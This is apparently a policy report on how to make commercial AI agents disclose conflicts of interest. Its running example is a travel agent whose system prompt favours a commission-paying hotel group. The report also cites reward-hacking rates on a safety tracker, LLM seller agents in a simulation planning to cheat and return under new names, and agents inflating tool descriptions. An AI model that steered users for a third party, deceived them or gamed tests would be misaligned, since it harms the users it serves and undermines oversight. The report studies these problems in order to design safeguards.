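Elsayed and Jones also surveyed 370 executives, 76.1% of whom rated transparent audit trails as critical or highly critical. This shows demand for records of what agents do, but the evidence for cards comes mainly from the ten interviews. They have built only a preliminary prototype. Their best idea is to generate the card automatically from the platform that runs the agent, so that its list of tools and permissions doesn't depend on anyone's memory or honesty. A hotel group's commission would not appear in the platform's data, because it is in a contract.

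Other proposals cover finding and identifying agents. Ghumare notes that A2A has no standard registry, so each firm has to build or buy its own catalogue. *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (2025) compares five approaches, including a central registry for MCP servers and Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, a managed directory for large firms. *Beyond DNS* (2025) proposes a record called AgentFacts, which adds signed capabilities, a fingerprint of the agent's software components, expiry times as short as five minutes and a way to revoke the record. *Towards Multi-Agent Economies* (2025) would put the A2A card's fields on a public blockchain, in a registry that anyone could join or that a consortium could curate. These records could help a chooser notice a fake agent, but they don't help much in spotting a genuine agent's conflict of interest, such as its vendor's partnership with a hotel.

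### A card for the travel agent

If Trip Booker's vendor combined the most useful entries from these proposals, it might publish this card (with invented details):

| Entry | What the vendor writes |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Finds and books the best trip for your budget |
| Owner and developer | The vendor's name and address |
| Connected services | Three booking sites and a payment service |
| Abilities | Searches, compares, books and pays |
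| Autonomy | Asks before paying |
| Access | Your payment card, for approved bookings only |
| Reliability | Right dates and place in 97% of 1,000 test bookings, November 2026 |
| Version and expiry | 3.2, valid for thirty days |

Except perhaps for the word "best", every entry is true. The card would help the traveller avoid an incompetent agent or one that spends money without asking. To learn about the partner hotel, she would need the answers to four more questions:

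| Question | Honest answer |
|---|---|
| Who pays the vendor? | A hotel group, by commission on each booking |
| Whose instructions prevail? | The vendor's partner rule, even if you ask for the cheapest room |
| Which defaults favour partners? | A partner's hotel comes first if it costs at most 15% more than the cheapest comparable room |
| What can change without notice? | The partners, the hotel ranking and the base model |

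The first answer isn't enough by itself, because a commission does no harm if every hotel pays the same amount. From the third, she can work out that she might lose up to €72 on a stay that should cost €480. The fourth is a reason not to rely on the other three for long.

These questions would still not reveal the non-refundable default, because it favours no partner. The card could also list the agent's main defaults, regardless of who benefits from them, for example "books non-refundable rates and searches three sites unless you ask otherwise". This would be useful even if the agent were perfectly loyal to the user.

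The schemes above require vendors to disclose little of this. None of the A2A card's 14 fields covers the vendor's income. Mittal's descriptor partly covers changes, through the model version and expiry date, but has no entry for payments. A conscientious vendor might mention the ranking rule under expected behaviour on the card that Elsayed and Jones propose, but another could list all three booking sites and leave out the commission. A policy card could in principle settle whose rule prevails if it included the vendor's own rules. *Law at the Speed of AI* points out that the A2A protocol doesn't cover the legal relationship between the organisations, so an agent that receives a task can't tell from the request what authority the sender has.

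The AI Agent Index, compiled by outside researchers, has no separate category for the vendor's income either. Its *Further Details* page groups 45 fields into six categories, and a question about commissions would have to go under one such as "company & accountability".

The A2A standard already lets vendors add the missing entries by declaring extensions under the capabilities field, each with its own identifier and settings. A group of stores could agree on an extension for partner payments, and an assistant could then automatically skip any travel agent that puts partners first. The extension would have to require each partner's name and the amount paid. Otherwise vendors might write "We may receive payments from partners", which would be true of so many vendors that the traveller would learn almost nothing from it.

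### How accurate app privacy labels are

App store privacy labels are the closest tested case to agent cards. Both are standard forms that developers fill in about their own products. Apple introduced privacy labels in 2020 and Google in 2022, according to *PrivPRISM* (2026).

*Disclosure Divergence* (Khatun, Bello and colleagues, 2026) compared the labels of 6,051 Android apps with their privacy policies. The comparison covered whether developers reported collecting or sharing each of 14 kinds of data, such as location and contacts. About a third of the disclosures disagreed, mostly because the label left out something in the policy. *Enabling Multilingual Privacy Policy Audits* (2026) found the same tendency in 2,047 Spanish apps.

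Khatun and colleagues also report at least one mismatch in over 90% of apps. This sounds worse than it is, because each app had 28 chances to show a mismatch. If each disclosure had an independent 8% chance of disagreeing, about 90% of apps would have at least one. The language model that read the policies made mistakes, with precision and recall of about 90% to 93% on a sample that people had checked. Many policies contained only general phrases such as "we may share your information", which Khatun and colleagues counted as sharing everything the app collected. The one-third figure is more informative, but it also compares two statements by the same developer, and some policies may claim broad rights that the app never uses.

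*PrivPRISM* describes an earlier study of more than 100,000 apps on both Apple's and Google's stores, in which 60% had labels that were inconsistent between the two stores. The two versions of an app may really differ, but probably not in 60% of cases. Some labels are plainly wrong. *Investigating Bystander Privacy in Chinese Smart Home Apps* (2026) found six apps whose developers declared on the label that they collected no data, although their privacy policies disclosed some collection or sharing.

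In *AVP-Inspect*, Xiong, Simhadri and colleagues (2026) ran 324 apps for Apple's Vision Pro headset for 20 minutes each and recorded the data that left the device. In 188 apps (58%), at least one transfer did not match the developer's disclosures, which included the label, the privacy policy and a file for Apple's reviewers. The Vision Pro is a new device with a small market, so developers of phone apps may be more careful. But a 20-minute test can miss transfers that happen only in unusual situations.

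Many of these errors seem to be honest. *PrivPRISM* cites research in which developers struggled with Google's abstract definitions and had no tool to show them what their apps collected. Xiong and colleagues trace most of the missing disclosures to third-party code that developers had built into their apps, and to the poor descriptions that came with it. Similarly, an agent vendor who copied a hotel-booking template without noticing the partner rule, or whose search tool adds somebody else's affiliate links, could write "no partners" on the card in good faith.

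Choosers also have to see a label for it to help them. *We Need a Standard* (2025) describes early research in which a privacy label helped people find relevant information, but it also says Apple's labels can be hard to find and are sometimes misleading. In the experiment with good and bad AI systems, an accuracy score beside each name helped people pick better ones. People can therefore use a short label shown to them when they choose, but they may not look for one. Software that reads A2A cards avoids this problem because it fetches the card every time, but a false entry would then affect every choice the software makes.

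Privacy labels are probably easier to check than labels about commissions would be. Xiong and colleagues could catch a false disclosure because the data had to leave a headset they controlled. When a hotel group pays the travel agent's vendor, the money moves between the companies' bank accounts, and nothing on the traveller's phone records it.

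## What agent indexes have found, and why vendors disclose selectively

Choosers don't have to rely on vendors to describe their own agents. In the AI Agent Index, outside researchers publish the same kinds of facts about 30 prominent agents side by side, which also shows where a vendor has published nothing. A firm could use the index to compare approval rules or safety documents, but not to find out whether a hotel group pays an agent's vendor.

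### How researchers compiled the 2025 index

Staufer and colleagues used AI research tools to find 95 candidate agents and then screened them. An agent had to work with little oversight, break a large goal into steps, change things outside the conversation and adapt to new tasks. It also had to be prominent, meaning that it had at least 10,000 web searches or that its developer was worth at least $1 billion or belonged to one of several groups of leading AI companies. It had to be publicly available, usable without programming skills and capable of general-purpose tasks.

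Of the 30 agents that met these criteria, 12 were chat assistants, 5 were browser agents and 13 were business platforms. The traveller's agent only books trips, so it would have been too specialised to qualify, however popular it was. Most trading bots would also be too specialised.

Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent from public sources such as documentation, terms of service and demonstration videos. Each researcher handled particular fields for all 30 agents, and a colleague checked every entry. The researchers tried some of the interfaces but ran no tests, so the Index mostly records what vendors publish about their agents. An entry of "None found" means the researchers found no public information, while "None" means they confirmed that something didn't exist.

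In December 2025, the researchers sent the companies their draft entries and allowed four weeks for corrections. Only 23% replied, with substantive comments on just four of the 30 agents.

### What vendors published and what they left out

Eight of the fields concern safety, including guardrails, third-party testing and known incidents. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of these 240 entries (56%). The share was 66% for business platforms, 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat assistants. Developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 agents, and 23 agents had no information about third-party testing. Claude Code had information in all eight safety fields, while Manus had it in only one.

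Staufer and colleagues count four agents with their own safety document, or system card: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. That count may be too high, because elsewhere in the paper they name only ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use as having a dedicated one. The Index's entry for Claude Code cites the system card for the base model, Claude Opus 4.5, which includes a section on the misuse of agents.

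In the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, published in February 2026, Staufer says many developers "tick the AI safety box" by documenting the base model but say little about the agent built on it. Even a complete safety report on the base model would not cover a partner rule in the agent's scaffold.

This gap also limits what choosers can learn by comparing vendors. Because most of the 30 agents share a few base models, two rivals may differ only in the parts their vendors don't document. Staufer warns that one model could affect hundreds of agents if its price rises, it has an outage or it becomes less safe. But the shared models also help evaluators, who can learn something about most of the market by studying a handful of them.

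Vendors publish much more about some subjects than others. Staufer and colleagues found at least one compliance standard, such as SOC 2 (an outside audit of how a company protects data), for 25 agents. Developers reported capability benchmarks for nine agents. HubSpot names the company that tested its security by trying to break into its system, but doesn't publish the methods or results. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds a similar gap for leading base models, whose makers rarely report results on responsible-AI benchmarks.

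Few vendors explain how their agents treat other people's websites. Staufer and colleagues found no clear statement for 16 agents on matters such as whether the agent obeys a site's rules for automated visitors. Six agents explicitly disguise their traffic as an ordinary browser's. This may help users reach sites that block agents, but it can also create problems for them. Amazon threatened legal action over Perplexity's Comet because the agent did not identify itself, which would matter to a customer who relied on Comet to shop there.

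### Comparison with the 2024 edition

The first edition of the AI Agent Index covered more than twice as many agents:

| | 2024 edition | 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | 67 | 30 |
| Fields per agent | 33 | 45 |
| Developer response rate | 36% | 23% |
| Published safety policy or framework | 13 (19%) | 15 (50%) |
| No internal safety results | 62 (93%) | 25 (83%) |
| No information on outside testing | 61 (91%) | 23 (77%) |

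The apparent increase in vendor openness between the 2024 and 2025 editions could be due entirely to a change in which agents were included. The 2024 edition included 18 academic projects and many small firms, and most of its systems with published safety tests came from a few large companies. The 2025 edition concentrates on companies like these. Five agents had published internal safety results in each edition, out of 67 in 2024 and 30 in 2025, so the share rose only because the index covered fewer agents.

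The researchers also changed the questions, keeping only nine fields as they were, adding 16 and deleting eight. They attribute the lower response rate to the absence of academic groups, which had replied more often in 2024.

### Later and rival indexes

In June 2026, the AI Agent Index website still presented the 2025 edition as its latest. Other trackers mostly cover base models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores base-model companies out of 100 and reports that the average fell from 58 to 40 in a year. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gives the new average as 41 and says the researchers made several criteria stricter. Some of the fall therefore comes from the stricter criteria, so companies may not have become that much more secretive.

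SemiAnalysis, a research firm, counted safety disclosures for 857 models from nine Chinese companies. According to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, it found published results for 31 of them, and only nine of those had results available by launch. It gave no comparable figure for American companies.

The AI safety startup Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker in December 2026, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. It tests behaviour on 17 benchmarks, instead of collecting documents as the Agent Index does. The reward hacking rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The tracker also covers manipulative design and excessive token use, which are more relevant to loyalty than anything in the Agent Index. But it compares base models working as agents,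 so it can't detect a rule that a travel vendor adds afterwards.

### What a blank entry can mean

Staufer and colleagues relied on public documents in English and Mandarin, so a vendor with a blank entry may have tested its agent thoroughly without publishing the results. SemiAnalysis gives the same caveat about the Chinese models. A firm considering a large contract should therefore ask the vendor, which may share unpublished results under a confidentiality agreement.

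The findings also don't transfer easily to most agents in a store. The 30 agents come from companies with a lot of money and a reputation to protect, and a two-person vendor probably publishes less. But some small vendors share everything, as the 2024 edition suggests. Sixteen of its 18 academic projects had released their code.

An index also goes out of date quickly. The Claude Code entry for the end of 2025 cites safety results for Opus 4.5, but by December 2026 Gray Swan was testing Opus 5.5. The number of blank fields has changed too, from the 198 out of 1,350 that the University of Cambridge reported in February to 227 in the current paper.

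### What the fields reveal about the vendor's income

Staufer and colleagues include a field called "Monetization/Usage price", but its definition covers only what the user pays, such as a monthly subscription or extra charges for storage. The Claude Code entry lists prices from $20 to $200 a month. The entry for the traveller's agent would be "Free", with no information about who pays for it.

Two other fields could help in special cases. The field for the developer's parent company would show that a travel agent belonged to a hotel group, but not that it had a contract with one. The field for governance documents covers the terms of service, where a vendor might mention its partners. The 2024 edition had a field for development costs but none for price or income.

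The Index has no field for payments from third parties, which is consistent with its purpose of documenting safety and accountability. Such a field would be easy to add, but the entry for most agents would probably have to be "None found".

### Why silence should give a vendor away

In theory, vendors should fill in blanks like these. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of an argument now known as unravelling: if sellers can prove their quality at no cost, buyers will take silence as a sign of poor quality, and every seller except the worst will disclose.

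Suppose five agents are worth 100, 80, 60, 40 and 20 to a buyer. Each vendor knows its agent's value and can either prove it or stay silent, but can't lie. Buyers pay an agent's proven value or, if its vendor stays silent, the average value of all the agents whose vendors stay silent.

| Silent agents | Price of a silent agent | Vendors that gain by disclosing |
|---|---|---|
| 100, 80, 60, 40, 20 | 60 | 100 and 80 |
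| 60, 40, 20 | 40 | 60 |
| 40, 20 | 30 | 40 |
| 20 | 20 | None |

The best vendors disclose because they don't want buyers to treat them as average. This lowers the average quality of the vendors who haven't disclosed, so the next-best have to disclose too, and so on. Good sellers leave Akerlof's market because they can't prove their quality, but here they can prove it, so they stay. If agents worked like this, nobody would need a law, because the traveller could assume that any vendor who didn't prove its loyalty was disloyal.

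### Where the argument fails for agents

The argument depends on proof being free. If proof costs 25, the vendor of the 100 agent still discloses, because 75 is more than the 60 it would get by staying silent. The vendor of the 80 agent then discloses too, since it would earn 55 instead of 50. But the vendor of the 60 agent would keep 35 after paying for proof, less than the 40 it gets by staying silent. Disclosure stops there, so buyers can't tell the 60 agent from the 20 agent.

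Proving an agent's loyalty is expensive because somebody has to inspect the vendor's accounts and the agent's rules, and inspect them again whenever they change. The Index's findings fit this explanation fairly well. Vendors often publish the results of standard audits, which many business customers probably ask for anyway, but rarely publish results from tests made for one particular agent.

The argument also requires vendors to know their own quality, and buyers to know that they know it. A vendor who copied a template may not know that it contains a partner rule. Suppose half of the vendors at each level have never tested their agent, and buyers can't tell which. A silent vendor may then have never tested its agent, or may have tested it and found a value of 20 or 40. Agents from silent vendors are worth about 51 on average (180/3.5), so vendors with bad results gain by staying silent,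 because buyers can't distinguish them from vendors that never tested. A vendor that suspects its agent would test badly may even prefer not to test it.

Some of this uncertainty often remains even after a serious incident, when the company has a reason to investigate. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that only 24% of the disclosures about 59 incidents fully explained the root cause, and 12% gave the exact model and version. Manifold Security, which collected these figures, sells AI security and so has an interest in finding such gaps, but operators could often have supplied the details it looked for.

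Silence harms a vendor only if buyers notice it. In the five-agent example with free proof, suppose three out of four buyers don't notice what a vendor leaves out and will pay 60 for any agent whose vendor stays silent. The vendor of the agent worth 40 can charge 60 and sell to those three, earning an average of 45 across all four buyers. That is more than the 40 it would earn by disclosing. Omissions are easy to miss in store listings because the listings have no "commissions" field that a vendor would have to leave blank. Showing these omissions may be an index's most useful contribution, but it helps only the buyers who consult the index.

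As with the lemons argument, buyers can learn from a vendor's silence only if they agree on what counts as good news. They don't agree about non-refundable defaults, so silence about one tells them little. A vendor that gives its agent away and earns its money from hotels also has less reason to impress buyers than one that charges them.

Evidence about base models also suggests that unravelling is weak in this industry. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* concludes that how much a company discloses depends mainly on how highly it prioritises transparency, and less on industry-wide incentives. If buyers reliably penalised companies for not disclosing, every company would face similar pressure to disclose.

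### Should disclosure be compulsory?

Staufer and colleagues think their results suggest that voluntary reporting is insufficient and that structured requirements may be needed. According to the theory, a requirement would add almost nothing if proof were free and buyers read silence correctly, since vendors would disclose anyway. It would be most useful for facts that a vendor knows and can easily state but that buyers don't think to ask about.

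A travel vendor that disclosed a 10% commission might lose customers to rivals who take the same commission without disclosing it. If every vendor had to disclose its commission, the honest vendor would no longer be at a disadvantage, and travellers could compare vendors.

There is little direct evidence on how much a mandate would achieve. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, scored 39 base models on 21 documentation questions drawn from the EU's AI Act. The average score was 26.9 out of 42, and the highest was 38, for Apertus 70B, whose makers designed it to comply with the Act. This shows that such documentation is feasible, but developers who set out to comply may already have been unusually open.

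One objection to a mandate is that people won't read the disclosures. If every vendor had to complete the Index's 45 fields, a traveller comparing ten agents would face 450 entries and could easily miss the ones about commissions. A short label would help, but somebody would have to decide what to leave out.

Vendors may also treat the duty to disclose as box-ticking and write something vague about possible partner payments. Or they could focus on the facts that buyers compare and neglect the rest, for example by publishing an excellent score on an easy booking test. The 2024 edition gave no scores, partly out of concern that developers would game the index with perfunctory, selective disclosures. This is a trade-off, because a public score encourages vendors to disclose as well as to game it.

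A broad mandate could also remove useful agents from the market. If it required a test costing 25, the vendor of the agent worth 20 would lose money even if the agent cost nothing to run. A developer who offers a free expense-sorting skill would probably withdraw it rather than pay for an audit, while a large company could easily afford one.

A law would also have to settle who must disclose what. Staufer and colleagues describe a deployed business agent as the joint product of a platform and its customer, neither of which can fully control or see the other's contribution. The travel vendor knows about its contract with the hotel group but may not know about an affiliate link that a search tool inserts. A disclosure duty on the vendor alone would miss the affiliate payment unless the tool's owner had to report it to the vendor.

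These objections are strong against requiring vendors to fill in dozens of fields, but fairly weak against requiring only a few. An honest vendor could answer the earlier questions about payments and partner rankings in a few lines, and the traveller could read the answers before she installs the agent, though this wouldn't stop a dishonest vendor from writing that nobody pays it.

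## Certification, guarantees and legal duties

The traveller can't check a vendor's claim that nobody pays it, so she needs either someone who can check it or a penalty that makes lying expensive. Outside testers, deposits, insurers and courts can each help, though most of them deal better with incompetent agents than with disloyal ones.

### Tests that others can repeat

In an attestation, a third party tests an agent and signs a statement of what it found. One careful test can serve thousands of customers, which spreads the cost of testing, but those customers have to trust the tester.

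Mittal would therefore have the tester act more like a notary than a judge. The tester would publish the test, the random seed and a signed transcript so that anyone could rerun the test and catch invented results. The tester's statements would go into a public log that nobody can edit undetected, like the logs used for website security certificates. Testers could also post a bond, which would go to harmed customers if a rerun showed inflated results.

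Hotel prices change all day, so nobody can repeat last month's live searches. A tester could save one day's hotel listings and replay them to the agent, including some where a partner's room costs 12.5% more than a comparable one. But the vendor could learn to recognise a public test and rank hotels honestly whenever those listings appeared. The tester could reduce this risk by using new, secret listings each month and publishing them afterwards.

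Mittal admits that a vendor and a tester who collude can profit until customers have seen enough results of their own. Customers also can't tell from a public log whether the choice of tests was biased. For example, a tester could leave out every trip on which the partner's room was slightly more expensive and truthfully report a perfect score.

*Toolflation* (2026) recommends that agent marketplaces themselves check vendors' claims against how their tools behave. In its simulations, AI agents instructed only to compete rewrote the descriptions of real tools from the Apify store. With every model tested, the new descriptions claimed more than the tools could deliver. With one model, they became so unreliable that buyers chose by position in the list. The vendors' original descriptions had served buyers well, so honest listings may get worse if vendors let a model write them.

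### Who pays the certifier

AIUC-1 is a certification scheme designed for agents, from a start-up called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). According to Sensiba, a firm with provisional accreditation to audit under the scheme, an auditor must review the agent's production code, configuration and logs. The agent is also tested with thousands of adversarial prompts meant to make it misbehave. BSI, the British standards body, audits operational controls for the scheme, which it says covers data privacy, security, safety, reliability and societal risks.

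An auditor who read the travel agent's configuration could see the 15% rule in the system prompt. But none of those five subjects obviously covers a commission from a hotel group, so the auditor might have no reason to report the rule. Adding a question about third-party payments to the audit would take little extra work, at least for rules in files the auditor already reads.

The larger problem is that the vendor pays for its own certificate. If it can choose its auditor, it has a reason to choose a lenient one, and auditors who want repeat business have a reason to be lenient. Credit-rating agencies had the same conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, when the banks that created mortgage securities paid for the ratings on them.

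AIUC also sells insurance for the agents it certifies. This gives it a reason to certify more agents, but also a reason to be careful, since an insurer that certifies a bad agent may have to pay the resulting claims. Rating agencies had no such liability. But the insurance gives AIUC a reason to be careful only about harms that lead to claims, and a traveller who doesn't know she overpaid won't make a claim.

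A store could reduce the auditor's conflict of interest by charging every vendor a fee and choosing the auditors itself. Governments can also check the testers. GovInsider's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* (2026) reports that Singapore's AI Verify Foundation planned to begin accrediting testing firms in the third quarter of 2026. Accreditation can help customers avoid incompetent testers, but a competent tester may still test only what the vendor asks for.

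Some certificates concern the company rather than its agent. UKAS, the UK's accreditation body, has been developing accreditation for certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. A travel vendor could manage its AI very well and still keep the partner rule, properly documented and approved.

### Deposits that the vendor can lose

A vendor can also back a claim with a deposit, which a third party holds and pays to the customer if the claim proves false. Mehta, Nichols and colleagues (2025), in *Market Design Interventions for Safer Agentic AI*, tested this idea with 250 people, using ordinary products rather than agents. Their working paper, *Truth Warrants Increase Economic Value and Accelerate Product Sales in Digital Marketplaces* (2025), gives detailed results for what seems to be the same experiment.

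Half of the participants bought from sellers who had only thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The other half used a market where sellers could also attach a deposit to a product. Each participant played up to seven rounds, with seven products to choose from and at most three purchases per round. Every seller claimed high quality. Products cost 10 without a deposit and 12 with one, and the deposit was 8.

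| What the seller offers | Seller's profit | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|
| High quality, no deposit | 4 | 4 |
| High quality with a deposit | 6 | 2 |
| Low quality, no deposit | 8 | −4 |
| Low quality with a deposit that the buyer claims | 2 | 2, minus a small fee |

A seller still earns the most from a sale by making a false claim without a deposit, so deposits can deter cheats only if buyers avoid products that lack one. Buyers did so to some extent. For a seller with no net rating, the working paper's regression implies sales of about 0.49 units per round with a deposit and 0.19 without one, compared with 0.37 in the market that had only ratings. This is promising for new vendors of loyal agents, who would otherwise have to sell at a loss while building a reputation.

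But total sales were 11.4% lower in the market with deposits, and buyers gained less overall. One reason is that products with deposits cost 20% more, while buyers had the same budget. Some buyers also lost the fee by challenging true claims in the hope of winning the deposit.

The working paper provides more evidence about buyers than about sellers, because its sellers were bots with fixed strategies, such as always cheating, or selling good products for two rounds and then bad ones. A deposit can't make such a bot more honest. The draft reports that false claims fell, but a note beside this finding marks it as still needing statistical testing.

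In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to play both buyers and sellers, so their sellers could respond to the deposit. Deceptive sales fell from an average of 45.8 per run with ratings alone to 14.0 with deposits, and the buyers' total gain nearly doubled. With ratings alone, every seller planned to cheat near the end of the game, and many intended to return under a new name. A deposit helps against both tactics because it is tied to a claim rather than to a seller's name.

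These results come from only five runs per condition, and some are puzzling. When Lei and colleagues put sellers under financial pressure and let them exchange messages, there were only 7.4 to 9.8 deceptive sales per run with ratings alone. The messages may have reduced cheating as much as the deposits did. In a price war, deposits made little difference (8.0 deceptive sales, compared with 9.8 without them). *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) also found that reputation and verifiable quality had ambiguous effects in markets of AI agents, and that it mattered more whether the agents' objectives included other people's interests.

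Deposits would be harder to use against disloyal agents. In the working paper's game, buyers learned a product's true quality after buying it, and a perfect judge settled every dispute. The traveller usually doesn't learn that her agent passed over a cheaper room. If steering her earns the vendor an extra €13, and she can prove it with probability *d*, the deposit has to be larger than

€13/*d*

This comes to €130 if she can prove one case in ten and €1,300 if she can prove one in a hundred. An honest vendor could probably afford €130, since it gets the money back. Tying that amount up for a month at 5% annual interest costs about €0.54.

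Settling disputes would cost more, because someone would have to decide whether two hotels were comparable, and some customers would make false claims, as in the experiment. The vendor should therefore stake its deposit on a precise statement, such as "no hotel pays us", rather than on "finds the best trip". A neutral party would still need the right to inspect the vendor's accounts.

### Warranties and insurance

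With a warranty, the vendor promises to pay but hands over no money in advance. Truth on the Market's *100% Guaranteed (Not a Guarantee)* notes that guarantees can signal quality, and that firms which offer them often gain a lot of business. A disloyal vendor can exploit this by promising to refund the difference if a customer finds a cheaper comparable room. If the traveller discovers her €60 loss one time in ten, the refund costs the vendor €6 on average, which is less than the €13 it gains by steering her. The guarantee would have to pay her more than €130, over twice her loss, to make steering unprofitable. A small vendor could also close before she claimed, whereas a third party would still be holding a deposit.

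Insurance solves that last problem, because the insurer pays even if the vendor has little money. AIUC's Rune Kvist told Fortune (2025) that insurance is an alternative to top-down regulation and voluntary commitments, and can push vendors towards better practices. An insurer that charges more for riskier agents gives vendors a reason to reduce mistakes. According to InsurTech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*, the voice company ElevenLabs was the first to obtain a policy backed by this certificate. The policy covers the actions of agents that ElevenLabs' customers deploy.

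This could work well for visible mistakes, such as a customer-service agent that promises a refund the firm doesn't owe. It is less suited to hidden steering. If a vendor has a thousand business customers and steers 3,000 of their trips a year, at a loss of €60 per trip, the customers lose €180,000 a year. If none of them notices, the insurer receives no claims and has no reason to raise the premium. Insurers also usually refuse to cover deliberate wrongdoing, so a customer who discovered the partner rule might have to recover the money from the vendor.

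### A duty of loyalty

The law could instead require the vendor to put the traveller's interests first. In *Designing Loyalty*, Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) propose such a duty for the companies that train the models behind agents and the companies that offer the agents to users. In the travel example, it would require them to:

- tell the traveller about the hotel group's commission
- stop the agent from steering her to the partner in ways that materially harm her interests
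- use her data only to carry out her instructions, unless she agrees to other uses
- obtain her consent before certain high-stakes actions

The second requirement is stricter than a labelling rule, because a vendor couldn't meet it just by disclosing partner payments. Genasci Smith and colleagues argue that disclosure helps only people who have alternatives and the time and skill to judge what is disclosed. A user may also never see the options her agent rejected.

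Human advisers already have duties like these. A lawyer who uses a client's information to trade shares breaches the duty of loyalty even if the client loses nothing. The same principle would bar an AI vendor that serves both sides of a negotiation from using the traveller's €140 limit to help the hotel. US investment advisers owe clients a duty of loyalty even when a program picks the investments, as with Schwab's robo-adviser. US stockbrokers may earn commissions, but must disclose conflicts of interest and recommend what is in the client's best interest.

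Many US states let a real estate agent represent both buyer and seller if both give informed consent. Owens and Law (2026), of the advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative, therefore overstate the rule when they write in *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman* that an agent can't do this. A similar consent rule for AI agents could let a traveller knowingly accept a free agent that earns commissions.

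Existing agency law probably doesn't cover a pre-built AI agent. Genasci Smith and colleagues explain that the law treats software as an instrument of the person who uses it, so the software can't owe the user any legal duty. The vendor isn't the user's legal agent either, because the user doesn't directly control what the vendor does. A legislature or regulator would therefore have to create such a duty.

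One objection to a duty of loyalty is that nobody can specify loyalty precisely enough for complex AI systems. Owens and Law reply that if companies can't ensure their agents act in good faith, this is an argument against deploying them, not against regulating them. The reply is convincing for the partner rule, which the vendor could delete, but less so for the non-refundable default, where even a vendor with no conflict of interest has to guess what suits each customer. A duty of loyalty should forbid the vendor from secretly profiting from that guess, but should not punish it for every wrong guess.

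The word "materially" would also cause disputes. A court might not consider €15 a night material for one traveller, even if thousands of other customers lost the same amount. A strict rule could make some free agents unviable, including ones that leave users better off despite the commission.

Genasci Smith and colleagues would first apply the duty in sectors such as healthcare and finance, although one of their examples is an AI travel agent that books an expensive affiliated hotel. The duty would apply only while an agent under the company's control acted for a user, so it might exempt someone who published a free template and had no control over the copies.

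Somebody would still have to detect the steering to enforce the duty. Lawsuits by individual travellers won't achieve much when each has lost €60 without noticing. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, argue that transparency about whose interests an agent serves solves only part of the problem, and that regulators need ways to measure what agents do.

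A regulator could check bookings much more cheaply than the customers could. In the example with a thousand business customers, the vendor steers 3,000 of 300,000 trips. If each check costs €10, a regulator that saw bookings as they happened could check 1,000 of them at random for €10,000. The sample would contain about ten steered trips on average, enough to justify inspecting the vendor's accounts. No single customer has a financial reason to pay for such checks, but together the customers lose €180,000 a year.

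### The legal position in December 2026

No general duty of loyalty applies to agent vendors in the US or the EU. The table shows which rules and proposals would apply to the travel agent's vendor if it were a small company selling through a store.

| Rule or proposal | Status | Does it reach a small vendor? |
|---|---|---|
| US ban on unfair or deceptive practices | In force | Yes |
| US guidelines on endorsements | In force, but untested for agents | Probably |
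| EU duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI | In force since 2 August 2026 | Yes, if it offers the agent in the EU |
| EU ban on favouring one's own products | In force | No, it covers only designated large platforms |
| US AI AGENT Act | Discussion draft as of August 2026 | Yes, if it counts as an agent provider |
| California's AB 1405, on AI auditors | Bill introduced in 2025 | Only through an auditor it hires |
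| Minimum duties for stores | Proposal | Indirectly, through the store |

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, enforces the first rule. In 2024, it took action against DoNotPay for exaggerating what its "AI lawyer" could do, and against Ascend Ecom and Ecommerce Empire Builders over promises that their tools would help customers make money. Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that these cases concerned false marketing, not conflicts of interest. The travel agent may still be open to FTC action, because its listing claims to find "the best trip for your budget" while its system prompt favours a partner. The FTC could treat that claim as deceptive without any new duty of loyalty, if somebody showed it the prompt.

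In its endorsement guidelines, the FTC asks for disclosure of connections that "might materially affect the weight or credibility" of a recommendation. A commission from a hotel group seems to fit this, but it isn't clear how the FTC will apply the guidelines to an agent that books without showing its user a recommendation.

The EU's AI Act requires less on this point. The agents in *Selling in the Wild* (2026), a study of AI sales agents, identified themselves as AI in their greeting, in line with the Act's transparency duties and a Californian law on bots. This protects a hotel receptionist who receives a message from the travel agent, but it doesn't inform the traveller of the commission. The Act's stricter rules cover high-risk uses, which don't normally include booking a hotel. The study also cites earlier research showing that disclosing early that an agent is AI reduces purchases.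 Disclosing commissions may have the same effect, which is a reason to make it compulsory for every vendor.

Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act is the proposal closest to the traveller's case. The June 2026 draft would require providers to register with the FTC and would forbid agents from benefiting their provider to the user's detriment. US states have moved cautiously. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, then replaced it with a narrower one in May 2026, before the original took effect.

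California's AB 1405 proposed a state register for AI auditors to enrol in. A register can make it easier to identify an auditor and report misconduct, but the traveller still gets no audit if her agent's vendor never commissions one.

Genasci Smith and colleagues also want vendors to report serious agent incidents to the FTC. One of their examples is an agent that books a costly partner hotel. The reporting bills before Congress in August 2026 focused on catastrophic risks from the most advanced models. They would mainly affect the companies that make base models, and a travel vendor could keep its rule favoring partner hotels and have nothing to report.

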